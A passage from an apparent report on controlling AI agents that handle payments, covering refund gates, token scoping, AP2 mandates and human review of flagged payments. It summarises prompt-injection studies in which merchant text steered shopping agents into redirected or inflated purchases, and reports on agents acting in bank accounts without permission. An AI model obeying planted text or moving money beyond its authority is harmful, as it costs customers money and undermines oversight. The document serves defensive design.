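| Duplicate | One refund per item | No earlier refund for the coat |
| Approval | A person approves anything above $200 | Not needed |
| Execution | The gate waits 30 minutes, then pays with a credential the agent can't use | She gets her $120 |

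The gate takes the customer's identity from her login and the card from the order, so the agent supplies neither and can't get them wrong. Any detail the gate can look up is best left out of the agent's request.

The frequency check has to reserve the money as soon as it accepts a request. Otherwise 500 simultaneous requests for $100 could all pass when only $100 of the daily cap is left.

Duplicate payments often happen when a connection drops and the agent, having received no reply, sends the request again. Payment software commonly prevents duplicates by paying only once for each reference number, but an agent may create a new number when it retries. The gate should therefore derive the reference number itself from the order and the item.

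An approval covers one exact amount, item and card, and any change cancels it. The gate also has to repeat its checks after the approval, because hours may have passed and someone on the phone line may have already refunded the coat.

Stantchev built his privacy filter into a package that includes several of these checks. The package caps spending per payment, per day and per recipient, rejects duplicate payments, and keeps a log in which each entry is linked to the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. He reports tests of the filter only, so it remains unclear how well the other checks work.

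Two details of his design could be risky at a bank. The package runs inside the agent's own program, so an agent that can run code might call the payment software directly and skip the checks. And if the shared record of past payments is unreachable, each copy of the package relies on its own memory, so a duplicate sent through another copy could pass. When a refund can wait, refusing it is better than relying on that memory.

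### What the rules stop and what they let through

| What the agent does | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Requests $1,200 for the $120 coat after misplacing a decimal point | Refuses, because the customer paid less |
| Tries to send a refund to an account number that a customer pasted into the chat | Ignores the number, because the request has no field for it |
| Requests the same refund again after a lost connection | Refuses |
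| Requests 400 refunds in a minute after a faulty update | Accepts 10 and refuses the rest |
| Requests a higher daily cap | Refuses, because the agent may only request refunds |
| Requests $120 for an undamaged coat because the customer lied | Pays |
| Requests $120 for the coat when the customer sent back a $30 hat from the same order | Pays |
| Requests a $20 apology for everyone who writes in, because of planted text | Pays 10 a minute until the daily cap |
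| Does nothing, although the coat really was torn | Nothing, because it receives no request |

Under these rules, the agent can refund at most $2,000 a minute without a person's approval (10 refunds of up to $200 each). If it takes 20 minutes to stop a faulty agent, the most it can refund without approval is $40,000, compared with $600,000 before the rules.

The rules are much less effective against customers who lie. One dishonest customer can collect $600 in 30 days, in three refunds of $200. A ring with 100 accounts can collect $60,000 in the same period, or about $2,000 a day, which is well below the daily cap. Lower limits would help, but they would also send more honest customers to the phone line.

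A better way to shrink this group is to have the gate check a fact that the customer doesn't control. If the gate pays only after the warehouse has scanned the returned coat, a customer who makes a false claim has to give up the coat. Honest customers then wait several days for their money, and the rule doesn't help with a parcel that never arrived.

### Separate identities and credentials that expire

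EFR's advice to give each agent its own identity becomes more important once there is a gate, because the gate applies rules based on identity. A stolen password works until someone changes it. The shop can instead run an identity service that gives the agent a token valid for ten minutes, for one customer's login and for refunds only. A thief who copied the token would gain little, because it could only be used to request a few refunds to that customer's own card. The token should stay out of the model's context window, since planted text could get the model to repeat it. Ordinary software can attach the token after the model has written the request.

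Short token lifetimes don't help against an attacker who controls the agent, because the identity service keeps issuing fresh tokens. The gate therefore also has to check on every request that the agent's identity is still valid, so that staff can revoke it at once.

*Least privilege* means giving a system only the permissions its task needs. The shop can apply this to each conversation by using short-lived tokens. While the agent answers a question about delivery, it holds a token that can only read orders. When the customer presses "request a refund" in the shop's app, the identity service issues a token for refunds on that order. The customer has to press the button because, if the agent could request the stronger token on its own judgment, planted text could make it do so.

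### Who may approve, and who may change a limit

*Dual authorisation* requires two separate parties to approve an action. In many finance departments, one employee enters a large payment and another approves it. If an agent enters the payment instead, only one person is involved, even though the software still records two steps. For the largest payments, the firm still needs a second person.

A second AI agent is a poor substitute for an independent approver if it runs on the same model or reads the same message, because text that misled one agent can mislead the other. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of the case also has little independence, so the approval gate should show the details from the firm's records.

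Customers can get around an approval threshold by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. Under the shop's rules, a customer can collect $600 in three refunds of $200 without anyone reviewing them. If the shop wants a person to review everything above $200, it has to apply the threshold to each customer's total for the month.

The agent must have no way to change its own limits. Storing them in a file it can't write to prevents direct changes, but the agent may still be able to edit records that the gate relies on. If it can correct the price on an order, it can raise the largest refund the gate will allow for that order. If verified customers skip a check, an agent that can mark a customer as "verified" can bypass that check. Developers therefore need to compare what the agent can write to with what the gate reads.

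Limits sometimes need to change, for instance when returns pile up after Christmas. Two people should approve each change, one of them from outside the team that runs the agent, and temporary increases should expire automatically.

### Precedents from securities trading

Some American brokers used to let customers' computers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them first. The SEC ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's software must check it against credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole. It must also reject orders that exceed set price or size limits or that look like duplicates.

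The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with narrow exceptions. It cannot rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders, even if the customer is a sophisticated trading firm, because the broker is responsible for the orders. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under this rule.

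The European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must count each order towards their limits as soon as they send it, which avoids the overshoot in the refund example.

The standard also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A refund agent could use the same rule, pausing after 50 refunds for the same reason in an hour. A firm may override the checks to send a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This is better than raising the limit, which would also let through every later order of that size.

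A gate for payments has to check the payee as strictly as the amount, but these trading rules leave out the payee. A faulty trading system can buy too many shares, but it doesn't normally send the firm's money to an account that a stranger chose.

### Signed authorisations in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The refund gate belongs to the shop that runs the agent. When a customer's own agent buys from an unfamiliar shop, the shop and the payment firms need proof that the customer agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof with digital signatures. A signature is a code made with a secret key. Others can check it without knowing the key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the signed document.

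AP2 uses three signed documents, called mandates. The Intent Mandate states what the customer wants, such as a certain running shoe in size 10. The agent searches shops and fills a cart, and the chosen merchant signs the Cart Mandate, which lists the items and prices. The customer's digital wallet then signs the Payment Mandate, which authorises one payment method for that cart. In a dispute, the mandates show what each party signed.

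The signatures don't cover how the agent chose the product. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that AP2's own security document acknowledges the danger. The document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Instead, it relies on constraints written into the mandates, such as a list of allowed payees or a range of amounts. These work like gate rules, because software checks them before the payment.

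However, the constraints are optional. AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents, and the one for purchases that a customer confirms in person has no constraints. Because the software finds no violations in an empty list, a developer who starts from that sample gets signatures but no limits.

### Valid signatures on bad purchases

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) describe the earliest published attacks on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, ten times under each condition. In ordinary runs, the agent ranked the products sensibly. When a merchant's product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent obeyed all ten times. In a separate test, a malicious user asked for other people's data and got it in two of ten runs. The signatures remained valid throughout. The results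 show that the attack is possible, but the tests used only one shopping request and one model, so they can't establish how common it is.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on the unmodified sample software, with a malicious merchant and an honest customer. They tried three kinds of planted text and proposed a defence against each.

| What the merchant's text does | Success without a defence | Proposed defence |
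|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment method | 90% of 50 attempts | Take the user's identity from the login, so the agent can't name anyone else |
| Tells the agent to add an item, raise a price or redirect the payment | 56% of 50 attempts | Compare the cart with the listing the customer saw |
| Claims that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | 73% of 90 attempts | Ask the customer to confirm the dearer product |

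The rates in the first two rows are high partly because the researchers kept rewriting the attack text to make it work better. The lookup attack began at 32% and the cart attack at 14%. A real attacker can do the same, so the final rates are the relevant ones for a bank. But they come from small, cheap models, and more careful models often refuse such instructions.

The claim about the discontinued product is harder to deal with because it contains no instruction that the agent could refuse. It succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time on 17 Google models, including the larger ones, and 41% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It succeeded in only 1% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. Merchants do discontinue products, so an agent can't just ignore such claims.

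The test of Google's consumer assistant is worrying for anyone who relies on a product's built-in filter. When the researchers pasted the sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. But when the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, which is how shopping agents get product descriptions, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials.

Louck's team also checked how AP2's optional constraints would have handled altered purchases from 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments. A ceiling at the displayed price of $349 rejected all 534 purchases inflated to $401.35. The same ceiling predictably accepted all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because their total hadn't changed. Simple limits like these are still clearly worth setting.

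The proposed defence stops extra items from being bought. When the agent shows a product, the software records its identity, price and currency. It later rejects any cart that contains an item missing from that record, a changed price, or a total that doesn't match the items. The method depends on the shopping agent recording the listing faithfully, so ordinary software should do the recording. The checks produced no false positives in the tests, which is plausible because they only compare numbers and identities.

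These comparisons caught none of the 68 carts where the agent had been steered to a more expensive product, because each cart contained a real product at its real price and matched what the customer saw. The defence instead asks for confirmation whenever a cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request. This flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 customers who had good reason to buy the more expensive product.

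The other eight customers had stated a budget, which the software treats as permission to spend up to that amount. Stating a budget removes the interruptions, but it also seems to weaken the protection, although Louck and colleagues say it does not. If a customer sets a budget of $400 and a false claim steers the agent from a $200 product to a $349 one, the purchase is within budget and goes through without a request for confirmation. The defence also misses a bad product sold at the lowest price, and it doesn't protect a customer who taps "confirm" without reading.

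### When customers give an agent their bank password

All of these controls depend on knowing that an agent is acting. If a customer gives an outside agent her account password, the bank's systems can't tell the agent from the customer, according to the law firm Hunton. The agent has all her permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank has no separate record of what it did.

In October 2026, the month after Meta launched an agent called Muse, several large American banks moved to restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab announced similar blocks on 16 October, according to Hunton. *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside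 Bank Accounts* (IBTimes UK) reports that Bank of America is also restricting access and that Morgan Stanley has started blocking agents.

Wells Fargo chose to shift the risk to its customers, though some accounts list it among the banks that block agents. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announces that from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank also reserves the right to block some tools. JPMorgan is doing both. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require AI agents to identify themselves and make whoever uses an agent responsible for its errors. Hunton reports that from January 2027 a further agreement will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer.

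Such terms determine who pays for a mistake but don't make mistakes less likely. The customer can't set a $200 limit on an agent that has her password, but the bank could if it gave the agent a separate login. American rules on unauthorised payments assume that a person is acting, according to Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), so it is unclear how much of the loss a bank can pass on.

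The evidence of harm is thin so far. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that unvetted agents were accessing accounts at US banks. She told CBS News that many were following instructions from customers who had shared their passwords, although some seemed to act without permission (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). One agent had phoned a bank to complain without asking the account holder. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money at that point, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Jones Walker later repeated an account of an agent that reset a customer's password and moved $100,000 without full approval, but did not name the bank or the agent.

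Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and Hunton cites a warning that agents could automatically move the money to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 would gain roughly $320 to $490 a year. One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* that the firm wants control over "authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but control over the experience also helps keep customers.

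The security argument is sound whatever the banks' motives, but it only justifies blocking agents that use the customer's password, not refusing to offer them a safer form of access. Most of the banks let approved services read balances and transactions. Schwab plans to let outside agents read balances and do research through an open standard for connecting AI to other software. The standard doesn't make a connection read-only by itself (IBTimes UK), so Schwab has to set that limit through permissions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also suggested read-only access as an option and called full access with the customer's password "a different risk category" (CBS News).

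Read-only access is safer, and it also suits the banks, since the agent can point out a better interest rate but the customer has to move the money herself. In August, Scalable Capital in Germany gave AI assistants more authority by letting customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to place trades. Hong writes that the customer had to approve each trade and that the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

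Blocking may also become less effective over time. Jones Walker warns that many agents are hard to detect because they run in browsers that reveal little about themselves, and some imitate human typing and clicking. Schwab reported blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week, while Muse had 2.5 million American downloads in its first weeks. The low number of blocked attempts may mean that few people use Muse for investments, or that Schwab detects only some of the attempts. Blocking every agent that identifies itself also gives developers a reason to disguise their agents. Meta is working on a standard way for agents to identify themselves, but it will be of little use unless banks give the agents that use it some access.

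A bank could offer an agent its own login that only lets it read balances and pay three bills the customer has named, up to $300 a month in total. The customer would confirm any new payee or higher limit in the bank's app, with a credential the agent doesn't have. An agent misled by a fake email could waste at most $300 a month, and the money would go to companies the customer already pays.

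## Decide where people approve, review or supervise

A policy gate can block a payment until a person approves it, but it can't ensure that the person checks it carefully or that the bank has enough reviewers. Careful review takes a lot of staff time, so the bank has to choose where to use it.

*Approval* means a person decides before an action takes effect. *Review* means a person checks the result after the system has acted and can reverse it if that is still possible. *Supervision* means a person watches the system as a whole, including how many payments it holds and how many customers complain, and can tighten its limits or stop it.

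| Form | When it can work | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | When the action can wait for a person | Errors the approver doesn't notice |
| Review | After any action, though it helps most while someone can still undo it | Harm that happens before the review |
| Supervision | Whenever the system is running | The first wrong actions, before anyone sees a pattern |

An instant euro transfer or a card payment at a till leaves no time for a person to approve it, so people can only review refused payments afterwards. An approver has hours to check a payment waiting in tomorrow's batch. Refunds are even easier to hold for approval, because the firm chooses when to send them.

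Where the payment network permits holds, they give a person time to decide whether to approve a payment. The example bank's system automatically holds the $4,800 transfer at 11.40 p.m., and an analyst opens the case some minutes later and decides whether to release the money. The bank automates the hold because it can be reversed, but leaves the release to a person because the bank can't undo it. This works only if an analyst reviews the payment before the hold expires.

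### How many analysts the bank needs

The earlier estimates allowed ten minutes for each alert. Suppose the bank shows analysts the customer's history on one screen, and the average falls to six minutes. The 2,320 flagged payments a day then take 232 hours. An analyst with seven productive hours in a shift reviews 70 alerts, so the bank needs 34 analysts every day, or about 48 on the payroll if each works five days a week.

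Spread over 24 hours, those 34 shifts put about ten people at their desks at any moment. They can handle 100 alerts an hour and about 97 arrive, but a queue forms even on an ordinary day because alerts come in bunches and some cases take half an hour. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the average.

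| Analysts at their desks | Average wait on a normal day | Wait for a new alert after four hours of double the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| 12 | 1 minute | 2.4 hours |
| 20 | Almost none | About 7 minutes |

Two more people on duty cut the normal wait from 16 minutes to one. They help much less when alerts double to 193 an hour, which is far more than 12 people can handle. Doubling is quite possible, since a retrained model that flags 0.2% of legitimate payments instead of 0.1% would nearly cause it, as would a wave of real fraud.

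With ten analysts, the queue grows by 93 payments an hour during the surge. Just over an hour into the surge, one-hour holds start to expire before anyone opens the case, and from then on the bank's default setting determines what happens to many of the payments. If the holds don't expire and the surge lasts eight hours, the backlog reaches about 750 cases. Once alerts return to normal, the ten analysts have spare capacity for only three or four cases an hour, so they need more than nine days to clear the backlog. Twelve analysts would need about a day.

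In practice, the workload would be heavier at some hours and lighter at others, since customers make fewer payments at night. The bank should match its shifts to the hours when alerts arrive, and work out in advance who else can review payments during a surge.

### Spend less time on small or reversible payments

The bank can reduce the load by requiring approval only for payments that are both large and hard to recover. In the invented breakdown below, some payments go to other customers of the same bank. Because the bank controls the receiving account, it can let the payment arrive but stop the recipient from moving the money until an analyst has reviewed the payment. A tenant's rent then arrives on time, though the landlord has to wait to spend it.

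| Flagged payments | Number a day | What happens | Cases analysts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $250 | 1,400 | The customer confirms with extra authentication, and analysts later check one in ten | 140 |
| $250 or more, to an account at the same bank | 230 | The payment arrives, but the money stays locked until an analyst reviews it that day | 230 |
| $250 or more, to another bank | 690 | The bank holds the payment until an analyst approves or refuses it | 690 |

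Analysts now read 1,060 cases, which takes 106 hours and requires 16 people instead of 34. They can also read the 690 urgent cases first. If alerts double, the urgent queue grows by about 11 cases an hour instead of 93, and borrowing a few colleagues could be enough to keep up.

The saving has a price. Say that 80 of the 320 frauds the model catches each day are under $250 and average $150, and that a third of those thieves hold the victim's phone and pass the extra check. The bank then releases about 27 frauds, worth roughly $4,000. The analysts' time it saves on small payments is 126 hours, worth about $5,000 at $40 an hour. On these numbers the $250 threshold barely pays for itself, and a higher one might not. (Analysts would have missed some of those frauds too, which helps the case for the threshold a little.)

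As with refunds, the threshold has to apply to a customer's total, in this case the total for the day. The bank should also recalculate the losses every few weeks, because the share of fraud below $250 will probably rise once thieves find the threshold.

### Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

This arithmetic assumes that a person who spends six minutes on a case decides better than the system did. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, can undermine that assumption. Some of the clearest measurements of this bias come from medicine.

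In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and even the most experienced only 45%.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors who had already taken a course on using AI diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice scored 85%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73%.

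Fraud analysts handle far more cases, with less time for each. *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment. Three professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases, first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation of which details had raised or lowered the score. The researchers tested three common methods of producing these explanations.

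The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and the explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A bank that prominently displays a high score may therefore make its analysts' reviews less independent.

Three analysts is a very small group, however. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with a setup closer to the analysts' real work, but found no evidence that the explanations helped. Neither result is strong enough to base a screen design on, but the second is a good reason to doubt a supplier who says that explanations will keep analysts alert.

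The bank can run the same test on its own screen. If hiding the score improves accuracy but raises the average review from six minutes to eight, reviewing every flagged payment would take 45 analysts instead of 34. Hiding the score only for larger payments, such as those above $2,500, would require far fewer additional analysts.

Wider research suggests that a human reviewer is worth having where people do the task better than the AI. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

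Phoning the customer on a known number is probably the best use of the analyst's six minutes, though many calls will take longer. The call can give the analyst information that the model lacks. An analyst who reads only the same data as the model may well be less accurate than the model.

### Send people the cases they are good at

Banks usually send analysts the payments with the highest scores. Researchers have proposed *learning to defer*, in which a second model assigns each case to a person or the scoring model, depending on which it predicts is more likely to be right. One analyst may be better at spotting stolen cards and another at spotting romance scams.

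*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for assigning fraud cases to analysts. The method accounts for the different costs of missing a fraud and wrongly blocking a payment, and for the limited number of cases each analyst can review. It cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler ways of assigning cases.

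The nine analysts in each test were simulated, so they never got tired or copied the model's answer. At a real bank, a system that learned from past decisions could also overrate an analyst who quickly approves everything out of habit, because that analyst would look very reliable on types of payment that rarely turn out to be fraud.

### The Financial Stability Board's forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 practices, four on running the organisation and eight on managing each AI system from selection to retirement. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them, with human oversight as the tenth. The Board's June draft describes six common forms of oversight. This report adds the payment examples below.

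| Form | What the draft means by it | Example with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | An analyst approves each release |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | The system refunds $20 alone but asks about $2,000 |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people to monitor the system | Software alerts a supervisor to an odd pattern of refunds |
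| Human-in-command | People set the system's autonomy and limits | A committee decides that an agent may never add payees |
| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the system | The night manager turns off automatic releases |
| Contestability | A person considers appeals | A customer gets a wrongly frozen account reopened |

A payment system will usually need several of these forms of oversight at once. A kill switch can stop a faulty update, but a customer whose rent payment the system blocked needs a way to appeal. The draft recommends human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives a health insurance claim as an example. With payments both often matter, so the bank can use human-in-the-loop only if it can hold a payment while a person reviews it.

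The draft also calls for "meaningful" oversight, by people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A night analyst who has to wake a director before releasing a payment lacks authority. One whose bonus depends on the number of alerts closed has an incentive to close them quickly. The draft proposes rewarding the quality of decisions instead, and having staff who didn't build a live system monitor it.

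### What the final text changed for agents

The June draft suggested that firms require approval for transactions above a set value, restrict access to payment systems, and keep an audit trail of agents' transactions. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the reason given in June, that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight". They could drift from what the firm intended without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly.

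In October, the Board strengthened its advice on agents, citing feedback and firms' growing interest in the technology. That revision introduced the risk-based triggers for approval, and CNA reports that the final text also calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses. The dropped phrase "synthetic employees" had come with advice to adapt human resources controls to agents. That advice might have led a bank to supervise an agent like a new clerk, with a probation period and then occasional spot checks. But months of good behavior are a less reliable guide to what an agent will do than to what a clerk will do, because an agent can fail the first time someone sends it a malicious invoice.

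The final report also describes tests at a large life insurer, where agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT.

Firms choose their own approval triggers, and some are much better than others. The June draft mentions calling in a person when the AI reports low confidence in its output, which is sensible for an honest muddle. But an agent that believes a forged invoice may be highly confident. A trigger works better if it depends on facts that ordinary software can check:

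- The account has never received money from the firm before.
- The account number differs from the supplier's last invoice.
- The payment takes the supplier's total for the month above a set amount.
- The agent read text from outside the firm during the task and is asking for something irreversible.

The last trigger will fire constantly for an agent whose job is reading invoices, so the firm may have to apply it only above a certain amount. Too many triggers bring back the problem of an approver who gets three hundred requests a day.

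### How to spot rubber-stamping

*Rubber-stamping* means approving what the system recommends without really checking it. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. It also treats constant overrides as a warning sign, since they may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, though. At the example bank, 86% of flagged payments are honest, so an analyst who releases them all unread is right 86% of the time. A careful analyst would release nearly as many. Timing is more informative, because someone who closes forty cases in a row in fifteen seconds each has probably not read them.

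The best way to check analysts is to plant cases with known answers. The bank adds two invented frauds to each analyst's 70 cases a day, using test accounts so that a wrong release sends no real money. After 20 working days, each analyst has seen 40 planted cases. An analyst who usually catches 80% of fraud will stop about 32 of them, while one who releases everything will stop none. One day's results would be too noisy to judge anyone by. The planted cases add about 3% to the workload, and the bank has to make them realistic enough that analysts can't recognise them.

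Planting is even more useful when the system is usually right. If only one in a hundred refunds that reach an approver is wrong, she may go days without seeing a mistake, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Approving refunds is a different task, but the approver has the same reason to stop expecting an error.

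If one analyst misses most of the planted frauds, training may help, but if the whole night shift misses them, it is probably understaffed.

The draft suggests using analysts' overrides to improve the AI. The bank should first exclude decisions by analysts who failed these checks, so that their careless approvals don't become training labels.

### AI as the first reviewer

A language model could review flagged payments first, close the easy cases and pass the rest to analysts. Boredom would not affect its reviews, and during a surge it could shorten the queue within minutes. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June draft as a move in this direction as human oversight reaches its limits. The draft says that machines may do most of the active monitoring in some cases, but people remain accountable for the result.

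Text that fools an AI approver can also fool an AI reviewer. If an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 100 wrong, and a second model catches 90% of wrong decisions in tests, the bank expects ten errors a day to get through. But if half of the agent's errors come from misleading text that also fools the second model, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and catches 45 of the other 50, so 55 errors a day get through. The bank won't discover this in testing unless its tests include text that fools both models.

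Buying the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, unrelated mistakes would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when they came from different companies.

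Giving the reviewer different information from the agent does more to separate the two. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board considers checking one model's output against another's most useful when the second relies on other data or methods. If the refund agent reads the customer's message, the reviewer should get only the order history, the warehouse scan and the amount, so that a false story in the message can't reach it. The reviewer will catch fewer of the errors that only the message would reveal, so the bank has to test the pair together.

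An automated reviewer's powers matter as much as its accuracy. If it can only send cases to a person, its mistakes waste time or leave the bank no worse off than it would be without the reviewer. Once it can close a case and release the payment, it needs its own action inventory. A reasonable compromise is to let it release small payments while an analyst checks a random sample of the cases it closed. If analysts check 50 releases a day and one in a hundred is wrong, they should see about one error every two days. They should then notice within a week or two if the rate rises to five in a hundred.

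The cases left for the analysts will be harder, so they will take longer than six minutes on average. If the AI closes half the alerts but the remaining 1,160 take ten minutes each, the bank still needs 28 analysts a day, only six fewer than before.

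## Test the system before giving it authority, and widen authority in stages

These staffing figures depend on error rates that the bank has to measure before the system handles money. The bank first tests the system on past payments, then runs it on live payments without letting it act. If the results are good, the bank lets the system act on a small share of payments and expands its authority step by step.

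### Past payments, split by time

The test payments have to come from a later period than the payments used to train the model. If engineers split the data at random, the model can learn about a scam from its June victims and then be tested on the May victims, an advantage it won't have in real use. *ChequeMark* (2026), which tests a model for detecting fraud in after-hours business deposits, has this weakness because it assigned clients to the training and test sets at random. It did keep each client entirely in one set, and it recommends a sequential split in future.

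Testing on a single later month can also mislead. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud system for eBay on payments from February 2026, chose the best version using March, and compared it with eBay's existing model on April to July. At whatever threshold caught 80% of fraud by value, 61% of the money that the existing model flagged in April was fraudulent, but only 19% was in May.

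Precision also depends on the proportion of fraud in the test data. Researchers often discard most of the honest payments to keep a test manageable. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a fraud agent on 16,140 payments, 5% of them fraudulent, and warns that precision on such a set doesn't carry over to live traffic. The example bank's model would have about 98% precision on that mix, compared with 14% on the bank's real payments.

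### Project Hertha and unfamiliar crimes

A useful test also includes kinds of crime that were absent from the model's training data. *Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, did this using artificial data on 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions over a year. The researchers added 2,000 money-laundering schemes that followed ten patterns. They trained models on seven of the patterns using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months, which also included the other three patterns.

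The project compared banks, which see everything about their own customers, with a payment system operator, which sees payments between all the banks but few details of each. In every case, the model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
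| Unfamiliar patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

A bank that tested its system only on familiar patterns would have expected to find 52% of illicit accounts, but would have found a third of those that used a new scheme. Some of that gap may be because the three withheld patterns were harder to spot anyway.

About 1% of the accounts were illicit, so a model that flags 1% of accounts and finds 44% of the illicit ones is wrong about more than half the accounts it flags. That error rate may be acceptable for a list of accounts to investigate, but not for automatic freezes. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. A bank could reserve automatic action for a small group like this and send the other flagged accounts to analysts.

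Suppliers sometimes claim that their software finds new kinds of fraud by looking for anything unusual, without learning from past cases. In Project Hertha, models of this type found only 6% of illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of their flags were wrong. The models trained on past cases did much better even on unfamiliar patterns.

These results come from a simulation in which experts invented the laundering schemes, and the data left out business accounts. Real criminals may also adopt methods that differ more from the familiar patterns than the withheld ones did.

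### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The bank doesn't know the outcome of every past payment. A cardholder may take two months to notice a fraud. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that the payment company Stripe left the most recent 60 days out of its training and test data for this reason. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites a study of eleven datasets in which measured performance fell as outcomes took longer to become known.

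Late labels leave the bank with out-of-date information, and a blocked payment may never get a reliable label. The eBay training data contained 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments whose outcomes were unknown. Qu's team used newer risk scores to estimate which blocked payments were bad, but they caution against treating these estimates as true labels.

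Stripe ran into this problem a year after its first model began blocking payments. Engineers trained a new model in the same way on fresh data, and it did much worse, both in testing and in use. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributes most of the drop to the old model's blocking, which had changed the data.

The remedy is to release a small random sample of the payments the model would block and wait to see which are fraudulent. If the example bank releases 1% of its 2,320 daily flags, it lets through about 23 payments a day. About 3.2 of them will be fraudulent, at an expected cost of $3,200. After 30 days the bank has about 700 outcomes, including some 96 frauds, so it estimates the model's precision at 14%, give or take 3 percentage points. Each released payment represents 100 flagged ones, so the bank can also estimate that the model flagged 9,600 frauds in total. Victims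 will in time report about 2,400 more that the model missed, which gives an estimated catch rate of 80%.

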